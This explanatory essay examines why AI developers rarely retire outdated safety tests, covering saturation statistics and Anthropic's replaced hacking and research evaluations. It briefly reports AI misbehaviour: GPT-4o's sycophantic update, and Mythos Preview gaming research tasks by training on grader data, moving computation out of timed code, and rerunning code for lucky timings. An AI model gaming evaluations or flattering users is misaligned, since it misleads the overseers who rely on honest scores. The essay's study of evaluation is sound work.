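# Retiring outdated tests from AI safety evaluation suites

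## How safety test suites grow, and why old tests stay

Before an AI developer releases a new language model, its staff run a large set of safety tests on it, called a test suite. They give the model prompts or tasks, score what it does, and compare the scores with a threshold or with earlier models' scores. Developers add tests in response to new dangers and public failures. Some older tests stop being useful because every recent model passes them, another test measures the same thing, or the score no longer tracks what the designers wanted to measure. Retiring a test means no longer routinely running or reporting it, whether or not anyone keeps it in working order. Whether that is safe depends a good deal on the kind of test.

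### What the tests are and who runs them

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, and developers use a low score as evidence that it cannot. For example, the biosecurity group SecureBio built a test of whether a model can design pieces of DNA that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on their orders.

A refusal test measures whether a model declines harmful requests or answers risky ones safely, so a higher score is better. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests that accompanies its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a sample prompt requesting ransomware that can spread through a corporate network. The company ran tens of thousands of harmful prompts per model, in several languages, and used an automatic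 grader to judge the answers. Claude Opus 4 answered harmlessly 98.43% of the time. A companion set of innocent questions on sensitive subjects, such as how to store ammunition at home, checks whether the model refuses harmless requests. Claude Opus 4 refused 0.07% of those.

Testers set the model up differently for capability tests and refusal tests. A model that declines to design a virus may still know how, so Anthropic does much of its capability testing on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. A refusal test needs a model with its safety training in place. Recent system cards also include alignment tests, which look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as deception or sabotage.

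Developers do most of this work themselves, and for now only those that test most face the problem of having too many tests. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5.1, that it ran most tests in-house and that outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, added their own. Other developers publish far less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, tabulated the dangerous-capability and misalignment tests that eight developers had reported by late 2025. It found no description of any such test from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba in the four risk areas it covered.

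People review test scores before making a release decision. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested several snapshots of the model during training and wrote up the results, and a separate team then criticised the write-up. Both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who chose the level of safeguards. They picked the stricter level as a precaution because the tests had not settled whether the model needed it. In a process like this, a few readers have to divide their attention among all the tests in the suite.

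### Sixteen months of growth in one developer's cards

Anthropic's cards give a rough measure of this growth. The contents pages of the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 list 107 numbered headings, the last on page 123. Those of the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 list 175, the last on page 210.

| Part of the card | Headings, May 2025 | Headings, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal tests, child safety, bias | 8 | 14 |
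| Misuse of and attacks on agents | 4 | 11 |
| Alignment, including reward hacking | 31 | 35 |
| Model welfare | 12 | 16 |
| Catastrophic risk, including hacking | 40 | 44 |
| General capabilities (coding, mathematics, office work) | 0 | 46 |
| Introduction and appendix | 12 | 9 |
| Total | 107 | 175 |

Most of the growth is outside safety testing. The chapter on general capabilities, which the 2025 card did not have, accounts for 46 of the 68 extra headings. Excluding the introductions, the appendix and that chapter, the number of headings rises by about a quarter, from 95 to 120.

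The refusal tests have new headings for disordered eating and election integrity. Suicide and self-harm, which was one topic among many in the general set in 2025, now has its own heading. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file for the model to read, went from one heading to six. The alignment chapter gained tests of whether a model can control what its written reasoning reveals and whether it can take a given action very rarely. Both abilities could help a model evade oversight.

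Almost all the headings that disappeared were for capability tests. The 2025 contents list sixteen tests of hacking and autonomous research, including the public hacking benchmark Cybench and six machine-learning engineering tasks, and none of those headings remains. Four newer hacking tests (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym) and some measures of how much the model speeds up Anthropic's own research replace them. But five of the seven kinds of refusal and bias test carry over. The two missing headings are a set of ambiguous prompts and StrongREJECT, a public test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

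Anthropic does remove some tests, despite the common complaint that nobody ever does. Its capability tests for hacking and research were completely replaced in under a year and a half, while its refusal tests mostly accumulated. Headings are a coarse measure, though, because a test can remain after losing its own heading. Three biology tests that had separate headings in 2025 share one in 2026. One of them, SecureBio's DNA test, shows how slowly a test can be retired. In several earlier cards, Anthropic had doubted that the scores were a good measure of the designs' biological viability. In September 2026 it said it intended to drop the test from future cards, and reported the results once more "for completeness".

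### How one incident adds a test

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published four days later, explains how the update got through. It had done well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of those good results. Staff had been discussing sycophancy as a risk for some time, and research on related problems was under way, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI said it was adding a test for sycophancy.

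OpenAI published the results three months later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations resembling real traffic, where a lower score is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers also fell, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

A second addition followed within the year. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that the company's safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive conversations, and identified long conversations as an area to strengthen. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), the company added two subjects to the standard safety tests for all future releases: emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania.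 The tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model of August 15 with the model of October 3 on eleven older test categories and two new ones, emotional reliance and mental health. The share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health. The starting scores were low because OpenAI had built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The October model's score on emotional reliance was its highest in all thirteen categories.

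Developers tend to respond to an incident with both a fix and a test, and by the time the test enters the routine suite, the fix has already raised the score to near the top. From then on, the test mainly serves to catch regressions, where a new model does worse at something its predecessors did well. It may go years without catching one, and its results then look much like those of a test that has stopped working.

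The additions were reasonable. The GPT-4o update, for example, clearly showed that a test was missing. But each added test stays in the suite by default and is run again for every release. After the incident, OpenAI also promised to explain even subtle updates, and by November 2026 its *Deployment safety* page listed a separate addendum for a single October update to GPT-6 Luna, one of its models. The testing load is roughly the number of tests times the number of releases, and both have gone up.

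Developers do save work, often by testing fewer model versions in full. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* describes running the "full suite" of pre-release safety tests on the model and treating most of the results as proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power per answer. Anthropic may skip its most laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps human participants, for models that do not advance the frontier. Both measures reduce testing without shortening the suite.

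### Why removal is rare

In 2018, Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues, safety researchers in older industries, coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that do nothing to make the actual work safer. Their study is a theoretical account of how clutter forms. *Safety clutter*, a June 2026 follow-up by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarises the three mechanisms the 2018 study proposed: duplication (several activities serving one function), generalisation (applying a rule where the risk is absent) and over-specification (more detail than the task needs). It also describes two asymmetries from that study. Adding a safety task is easier than removing one, and incidents or outside pressure regularly prompt additions, while people hardly ever have occasion to look for things to remove.

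In the follow-up, Raheemy and colleagues tested how far these ideas match what people in construction see. They held three day-long focus groups with 29 safety professionals, then spent about 200 hours shadowing crews on 11 building sites. Workers described checks that were added after an accident and kept after the job had changed. The resulting classification has eleven types of clutter, including "obsolete" practices, which persist out of habit after the context or technology has changed. They also warn against treating whole activities as clutter, since a useful check can contain a few useless steps.

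In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk to Queensland's workplace safety regulator, Provan (2020) described a mining site where managers were proud of a card that workers filled out before each job to identify hazards. Provan asked how they knew it worked, and they answered that people filled it out. So they went through the past month's cards, about 8,000 of them, and found two that named a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so the worker did it and ticked the boxes as usual.

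Stopping a safety activity is hard even when everyone suspects it is useless. Provan said that whoever proposes dropping a form seems not to care about safety, and that colleagues fear prosecution if an accident follows. Adding an activity requires less proof than removing one. A researcher quoted in *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, an article from the safety-software company myosh, said that none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding an activity.

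How much of this applies to AI testing is debatable. A form takes up a worker's time at the start of every shift, whereas an automated test uses computing power and some of a reviewer's attention. The construction evidence also rests on practitioners' judgments of what was useless, not on measurements of accidents before and after a removal. Provan's stronger claim, that clutter makes organisations less safe, is plausible, but Raheemy and colleagues write that a direct causal link to serious injuries needs more evidence. The finding that safety measures are easier to add than to remove applies best, because it depends on who gets blamed and what prompts a change, and both matter for AI developers too. If a developer retires a test and a model then fails in the way the test checked for, everyone can see the mistake, but when a reviewer catches a problem because the suite was shorter, nobody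 can tell that this was the reason.

Old tests may also stay simply because removal does not occur to people. Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and colleagues reported eight experiments on this tendency in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, published in Nature in 2021. In one, 197 people received a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner, and were asked to make the roof steady enough to hold a brick over a toy figure's head. They earned a dollar for success and paid ten cents for each piece they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit directly on the layer below. Of the participants who received only these instructions, 41% removed the block, compared with 61% of those who also read that removing pieces was free.

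The instructions had never put a price on removal, so the reminder added no real information and only brought the option to mind. In the other experiments, people found the subtractive answer less often when a second task occupied them, and more often when they had several chances to notice that adding was a poor strategy. The team also looked at suggestions that a university's staff and students had sent to an incoming president, and only 11% involved removing something.

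Adams and colleagues chose puzzles in which subtraction was a good answer, so their experiments show that people miss it, but not how often it is right. A safety test might also have a hidden function, unlike a block under a toy roof. For developers, the results suggest only that those who never put removal on the agenda will probably consider it too seldom.

One good reason to keep an old test is that an unbroken series of scores lets readers compare this year's model with last year's. When Anthropic updated a virology test in 2026, it checked the new version against the old one for this purpose. A less respectable reason is that near-perfect scores look good in a public document. In August 2025 OpenAI described its older refusal set as "relatively saturated", meaning that the best models score near the ceiling and the test no longer distinguishes between them. It still published the results,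 alongside those from a harder set, and said it planned to stop publishing the older set's results.

### What an extra test costs the others

The cost of keeping everything is partly money and computing time. The less obvious part is statistical, and a little arithmetic brings it out.

A false alarm is a test result that signals a fault where there is none. Suppose a suite has 100 independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm on a model with no faults. A run on such a model then has a 1 − 0.95^100 chance of at least one false alarm, or about 99.4%, and produces five on average. With ten tests, the chance of at least one would be about 40%.

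If the model has one real regression and the right test always catches it, reviewers see that alarm along with about five false ones, so roughly one alarm in six is real. They have to either investigate all six or develop a habit of explaining alarms away.

In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI discusses five categories in which the main GPT-5 model did worse than GPT-4o on the harder refusal set. The company attributed three of the declines to natural noise. The other two were statistically significant, but after reading the offending answers by hand, researchers judged one of them to be of low severity.

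The textbook remedy is a stricter threshold for each test, which makes each test less sensitive. To bring the chance of any false alarm across 100 tests back down to 5%, each test can have only about a 0.05% chance of giving one. If a regression is three times as large as the standard error of the measurement and the noise is normally distributed, a test with the 5% threshold catches it 91% of the time, but with the strict threshold it catches it only 39% of the time. Every test in the suite loses sensitivity because of the others, including the useless ones.

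Real tests share a model, a grader and often a style of prompt, so their results are not independent. When results are correlated, more runs have no false alarms and the bad runs have several at once, but the average stays at five per run.

Averages have the opposite weakness, because they can hide a large fall on a single test. If a developer averages 50 test scores and a model falls 20 points on one test, the mean falls by only 0.4 points. Suppose the measured change on each test has a random error of 2 points. The fall is then ten times the noise on that test. The mean has an error of about 0.28 points, so its fall is 1.4 times the noise, which a reviewer would reasonably ignore. Retiring 25 tests whose scores never change would double the fall in the mean to 0.8 points. Reading all 50 scores separately would also reveal the fall, but each test would add its own chance of a false alarm.

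## How saturation is measured

A developer who wants to retire tests whose scores no longer move needs a rule for identifying them. Most research on such rules covers benchmarks, the standard tests that many developers run and report. Some of the rules are simple cutoffs. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a study of 39 models, counts a benchmark as saturated once the best scores pass 90%. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) counts it as saturated when the gap between the best and median models is at most 5% of the score range. Neither rule accounts for the number of questions, even though a two-point gap is one question on a test of 50 and a thousand questions on a test of 50,000.

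*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a saturation index that compares the spread of the top five scores with the random error in those scores.

### The index, step by step

A test's questions are a sample of all the questions its designers could have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a score s on a pass-or-fail test, Akhtar and colleagues estimate it as

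SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / m )

where m is the "effective" number of questions. By default they set m to the square root of the real number, so a test with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22.

The gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth model's, s₅, has an error of its own, which combines the two:

SE(gap) = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

The normalised range is the gap divided by its error, R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap), and the saturation index is S = exp(−R²). If all five models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, S falls towards 0. Values of S below 0.01 count as "very low", those up to 0.3 as "low", up to 0.7 as "moderate", up to 0.9 as "high", and from 0.9 as "very high".

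These labels do not match the usual test of statistical significance. The conventional threshold, a gap of 1.96 standard errors, gives an S of about 0.02, so "low" saturation includes many cases in which the gap between the top models is not statistically significant.

### One pair of scores, three verdicts

Suppose a test has 500 questions, the best model scores 99% and the fifth scores 97%. The two values of s(1 − s) are 0.0099 and 0.0291, which add up to 0.039. Dividing by 22.4, the square root of 500, and taking the square root of the result gives an error of 4.2 percentage points, about twice the 2-point gap between the two models. The index is then 0.80, or "high". Dividing by 500 instead reduces the error to 0.9 points and the index to 0.006.

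| Effective number of questions | Error of the gap | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7 points | 0.10 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 22.4 (the default) | 4.2 points | 0.48 | 0.80 | High |
| 500 (all of them) | 0.9 points | 2.26 | 0.006 | Very low |

Someone who retires every test labelled "high" or above would drop this test under the default but keep it under the full count, even though the models and their answers are the same.

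Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the question count because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full counts the largest would have looked unsaturated almost automatically. The square root makes sense for comparing sixty benchmarks, but much less for judging a single test. In their figures for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test with 2,500 questions, the best model led the fifth-best by 11.4 points, yet the default gives an R of only 1.23. Read as a significance test, that R would mean the lead could easily be luck, whereas with the full count the lead is 8.7 standard errors.

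The authors checked how much the settings matter by recomputing the index for all sixty benchmarks:

| Settings compared | Rank correlation | Benchmarks keeping their label |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models or top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Square root of the questions, or 1 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Square root of the questions, or all | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The paper concludes that the order of the benchmarks is stable and that most label changes are to a neighbouring label. Both points are fair, but a retirement rule depends on the level of the index, not the order of the benchmarks, and only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep their label when all the questions count. The paper still recommends that benchmarks have criteria for revision or retirement once their indices "consistently exceed high thresholds". On this evidence, the index is a reasonable way to choose which tests to look at first, but it seems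 a poor trigger for removing them.

### Measuring the error instead of assuming it

A developer with its own question-by-question results can do better than either setting. Some questions in a test overlap, which is a good reason to count fewer than the test contains. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, shows how to measure the effect. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP is equivalent to about 1,030 independent questions, compared with 98 under the square-root default.

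The index also treats the models as if they had answered different questions, although they all answer the same ones. If two models tend to fail on the same questions, the choice of questions affects both scores similarly, and its effect largely cancels out of the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the formula that ignores this "unnecessarily weak". HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has 164 questions, and for models that score around 50%, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 points. Comparing the models question by question reduces it to 8, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

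In the 500-question example, the size of this correction depends on which questions the models got wrong. If the best model's five failures are all among the fifth model's fifteen, the gap is 3.2 standard errors. If the two models have no failures in common, it is 2.2. The best and fifth models are also the extremes of a group, which makes a large gap more likely by chance. Among five equally good models, the gap between top and bottom would exceed about 2.7 standard errors one time in twenty. The scores are therefore good evidence of a real difference if the failures overlap completely, but weak evidence if they do not overlap at all. Public leaderboards usually give only the totals, which do not show the overlap. For readers who have the full results, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to several models at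 once.

### Stagnation

Sometimes the best models cluster well below a perfect score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and define it separately from saturation, but the index cannot distinguish the two because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling and does not account for how far that score is from 100%. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, has an index of 0.92. LiveBench, a general benchmark with regularly refreshed questions, has an index of 0.99 with top scores near 79%. Ranking by the index alone would put LiveBench ahead of MATH-500 for retirement, even though the best models still miss about a fifth of its marks.

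Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, grouped benchmarks by type of task. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks also had a high index, but their top scores were well below the maximum, as were those of two question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions. Majumdar suggests that the right output in some tasks depends on things missing from the prompt, such as the reader's taste, which no model of any size can supply. If so, those scores will not rise.

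Akhtar and Reuel (2026) note in conference slides on their study that other plateaus can end after a breakthrough in how developers build models, and they give the example of ARC-AGI V1, a set of abstract puzzles. A flawed test may also cause a plateau. OpenAI reported that in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions.

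A test that is too hard for current models should stay, while one with broken questions needs repair, and a developer has to read the failed questions to tell which it is. Song and Park (2026) similarly argue in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* that comparing leaderboard scores does not reveal the causes inside the dataset. Their shortcut for multiple-choice tests is to replace the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious, and send any question that models still get wrong to a human reviewer. Some of those questions turn out to be fine, so the method only narrows down what people have to read.

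### What the sixty benchmarks showed

Akhtar and colleagues started from 61 developer reports, kept mainly benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them, and added others to fill gaps. Of the resulting 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation under the default settings. Most of the 60 test general knowledge, mathematics or coding. AIR-Bench, which checks how models handle prompts in risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies, is one of the few safety tests. The finding that nearly half the benchmarks were highly saturated therefore can't be assumed to hold for safety suites.

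The study describes age as one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation, but the raw difference is small. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that summarises the results, gives a saturation rate of 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those under two years old. With 60 benchmarks split into age groups, a difference of about 12 points amounts to a few benchmarks, so a developer could not sensibly retire a test for its age.

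Test size was the other consistent predictor, and larger benchmarks were less saturated. Some of this pattern must come from the formula itself and would appear even if size had no effect on how models score. If the 500-question test above had 50,000 questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.80 to 0.10 under the default. The result is not wrong, because more questions do give a finer measurement.

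Keeping test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation. The paper presents this as a challenge to a common assumption and suggests that years of optimising against a familiar format compress the scores even when no question leaks. That may be right, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, chance would produce that result about 6% of the time, so a simple count could not have shown a benefit at the usual 5% level. The comparison of answer formats is more convincing, with no meaningful difference between the 28 benchmarks with fixed options and the 31 with free answers.

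All of these results also depend on which models were on the leaderboards at the time. The spread on Humanity's Last Exam was 11.4 points, but *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) later reported a spread of 26.4 points among the top five models.

### How much a single question contributes

A test with a high index may still contain some useful questions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can help to find them. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The probability that the model passes the question is

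P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

and the information the question provides about that model's ability is a²P(1 − P). This is largest when P is one half. A question that half of comparable models pass therefore provides 0.25a², and one that 99% pass provides 0.0099a², about 25 times less. If the questions discriminate equally well, 500 of the easy kind are worth only about 20 of the other. The question itself need not change for this to happen, because information falls as the models' ability moves away from its difficulty.

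*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, a set of 1,000 hostile conversations called Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. Their estimated abilities still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, which the paper presents as evidence that the method can distinguish models that look equally safe. This evidence seems a little weak, because the method uses a logarithmic scale that already places scores of 95.7% and 99.9% far apart, and its ranking hardly differs from that of the raw scores. Also, a model that failed once in 1,000 conversations might fail three times if tested again.

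Their results on how many prompts a test needs are more useful to someone with too many tests. On AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts, a procedure that picks each prompt based on the model's earlier answers needed only six to come close to the full test's ranking (rank correlation 0.91). On Anthropic Red Team, it needed 51. A developer that needs only a ranking could therefore shrink some tests to a fraction of their size instead of retiring them.

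Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the estimates hold only for the models they tested and are not fixed properties of the prompts. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that, for the very strongest and weakest models, the standard calculation puts the information in many questions at almost zero, partly because it treats the questions' estimated difficulty as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those estimates can change which questions look worth keeping. This matters to developers because their newest model will often be the strongest one tested.

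Saturated questions may also have value that pass-or-fail scores don't capture. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other groups took questions that the three best older models had all answered correctly. They had a language model compare the full records of newer models' correct answers, in pairs, with those of older models. They used the comparisons to predict how the newer models would do on harder questions. Their squared error was 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline that gave every new model the older models' average ability.

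That baseline assumes no progress, so it is easy to beat, yet the method failed to beat it in four of the ten half-year periods the team examined for mathematics and science. The method also underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It is a good reason to store full transcripts when retiring a test, but it cannot yet replace a harder test.

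### Ranking models and passing them

All of these methods measure how well a test separates models from one another. Miller writes that a score usually has no inherent meaning and mainly makes sense in relation to other models' scores. In many safety tests, however, a score has meaning on its own, because the developer is checking one model against a limit it must meet. Regulators use tests this way too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review from the European Commission's research centre, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to play a large part in showing that high-risk systems meet the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

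Suppose five models each answer 495 of 500 harmful prompts safely. The index is exactly 1, the highest possible value, and the test cannot rank them. But five failures in 500 put each model's failure rate on prompts of this kind between about 0.3% and 2.3%, with 95% confidence. If the developer's limit for release is 3%, all five models meet it. On another test with 500 prompts, the top five models might score between 70% and 90%. The default index would be about 0.05, which is "low", and all five models would be far over the limit. A developer that retired tests by their index would keep the second test and drop the first, although the first test's results had just shown that all five models met the limit.

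## Dangerous-capability tests that models have mastered

Near-perfect scores are less useful on a dangerous-capability test, where low scores are the reassuring ones. If five models each solve 99% of a set of hacking problems, the developer learns only that the problems are too easy to show that any of the models is harmless. It is reasonable to drop the test then, but dropping it doesn't settle whether the models are dangerous.

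### How a low score rules something out

If any model capable of a harm would pass a test, then a model that fails the test cannot do the harm. Anthropic applied this reasoning in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which used a set of small research projects to check whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do most of the projects could not do the job. It set the pass mark at 0.6, low enough that it could confidently rule out any model below it. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, and a score above the mark meant only that people had to look more closely.

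Passing a dangerous-capability test does not prove that a model can cause the harm, because the test usually covers only one of the abilities needed to cause it. Some tests therefore have two thresholds. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the ability being tested and a score above 80% as evidence for it. Scores in between required more testing.

Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators start with a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would fail the test 5% of the time and a harmless one 80% of the time. A failure would lower the chance of danger to about 1.5%. If general progress then improves harmless models until they also fail only 5% of the time, the chance stays at 20% whatever the result. The developer can drop the test without losing any evidence, but still has to address the 20% chance that the model is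 dangerous.

Because the argument depends on models failing the test, the errors that matter are those that make a score too low. One of Anthropic's engineering tasks asks a model to speed up low-level computing code. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold one about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the company's standard tools, which is below the 8-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental set, which is above the 40-hour mark.

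### Cybench and CyberGym

Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles from hacking competitions in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a short description. Three of Anthropic's 2026 system cards show how the company stopped relying on these two tests and on the AI-research tasks discussed below.

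| Test | February (Opus 4.6) | April (Mythos Preview) | September (Mythos 5.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, single attempt | 93% | 100% | Absent |
| CyberGym, single attempt | 66% | 83% | Retired |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | Not yet built | Introduced | 98% |
| Automated AI-research tasks | Most marks passed | All marks but one passed | Not run |

In February, Anthropic reported single-attempt Cybench scores of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79% for Opus 4.5 and 93% for Opus 4.6. With 30 attempts at each challenge, Opus 4.6 solved every one. The 30-attempt result matters more for ruling out a dangerous capability, because a real attacker can also try again. Cybench had therefore stopped being evidence of safety, though its single-attempt scores could still rank models.

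Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved each of its 35 challenges in all ten attempts. Anthropic wrote that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models and that it was considering whether to keep reporting contests of this kind. It had also found grading errors that counted successful answers as failures, so some earlier scores had been too low. By September, Anthropic had dropped Cybench from the card.

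Anthropic retired CyberGym with less discussion. In September, it mentioned in a sentence introducing a replacement that it had retired the test "due to saturation". The February card had already listed CyberGym among the tests that Opus 4.6 had saturated, although a third of its tasks were still unsolved. That does not meet any of the usual definitions of saturation, and Mythos Preview later scored 17 points higher.

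Anthropic probably lost less than the scores suggest when its models mastered Cybench. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, set no formal threshold for hacking when Opus 4.6 came out. There was no limit to check models against, so Cybench mostly gave a general picture of progress.

The replacement tests are harder. ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks, requires a model to turn a known flaw into a working attack, while CyberGym only required reproducing the flaw. Another test, built on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, gives the model fully patched software and no hints. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of its runs on this test, about the same as its two predecessors, but got the top score, for taking control of the program, on only 17 of roughly 830 targets. Models can therefore still improve a lot on it.

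Models have almost no room left to improve on the Firefox 147 test, in which they try to build attacks from known crashes in an old version of the browser. Before the test existed, Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250, less than five months after the test first appeared in a system card. Anthropic hasn't stated what score on any of the four current hacking tests would move a model into its higher risk tier, so even the tests on which models can still improve can't alone rule out that a model belongs there.

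### The AI-research tasks and what took their place

The suite that included the speed-up task also tested whether models could forecast time series, train a simulated four-legged robot and write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, among other things. Anthropic formally treated failure on this suite as evidence that a model lacked skills it would need to automate AI research. By April, Mythos Preview had passed nearly every threshold. Anthropic concluded that the suite could no longer show that a model lacked those skills, and in September it did not run any of the tasks.

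Mythos Preview fell short on one task, passing 77.2% of the harder compiler checks against a threshold of 90%, which represents about 40 hours of expert work. A single failure among so many passes is weak evidence, so dropping the whole suite was defensible. But the April run also revealed two forms of cheating that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In one task the model moved its computation outside the timed part of the program, and in another it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Because a mastered test can still reveal something its designers were not looking for, there is reason to archive it and run it occasionally.

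Staff judgement became the main evidence. The Responsible Scaling Officer decided that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic also used staff surveys. In February, it asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. Five said it already was or probably could be. Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16 after going back to all five, some of whose other answers had seemed inconsistent. Each had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

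That procedure is hard to defend as measurement. The card describes no similar follow-up with the eleven who had said no, so the number could only go down. In April, one of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview was already such a replacement, and four gave it even odds of becoming one with three months of work. Anthropic wrote that it suspected those numbers would also fall after a clarifying conversation, but this time it did not follow up.

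Anthropic also began tracking a capability index, which uses item response theory to combine hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model. Concerned that AI might already be speeding up AI research, staff compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. Recent improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where they placed the break between the two periods. Anthropic attributed the increase to advances by human researchers, which it confirmed by interviewing them, and conceded that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

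Saturation also affects an index like this, which was meant to get around it. Most of the benchmarks in the index are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes the model's score imprecise. In September, Anthropic estimated Mythos 5.1's score at 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. Opus 5, the previous leader, had scored 160.7.

Anthropic defends relying on judgement by arguing that the remaining gap between models and researchers is in work that is hard to turn into a test. Staff said that Mythos Preview struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks, understand the organisation's priorities and verify its own claims. The model tends to do well on tasks defined clearly enough to score automatically. Anthropic published a few examples of failure, including one in which the model reran identical code in about 160 further experiments to try to get a favourable timing by chance.

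This argument has some merit, but an obvious objection is that judgement has replaced measurement. The judges work for the company that wants to use and sell the model, outsiders cannot check their impressions, and the company did not set in advance what result in the February survey would count as crossing the threshold. Staff also chose the published examples because the model had failed in them, so the examples illustrate the judgement but do not test it. Anthropic concedes much of this. It called reports from its own users "inherently subjective" and said it was less confident in its April conclusion than in its conclusion for any earlier model.

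By September the objection was somewhat weaker, because Anthropic had built a new test, CoBench, with a stated threshold. The model works in a past snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages, and must find the cause of a real problem that engineers solved. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. The result therefore rules out that capability in the way older tests once did, although Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, which staff had found somewhat less useful.

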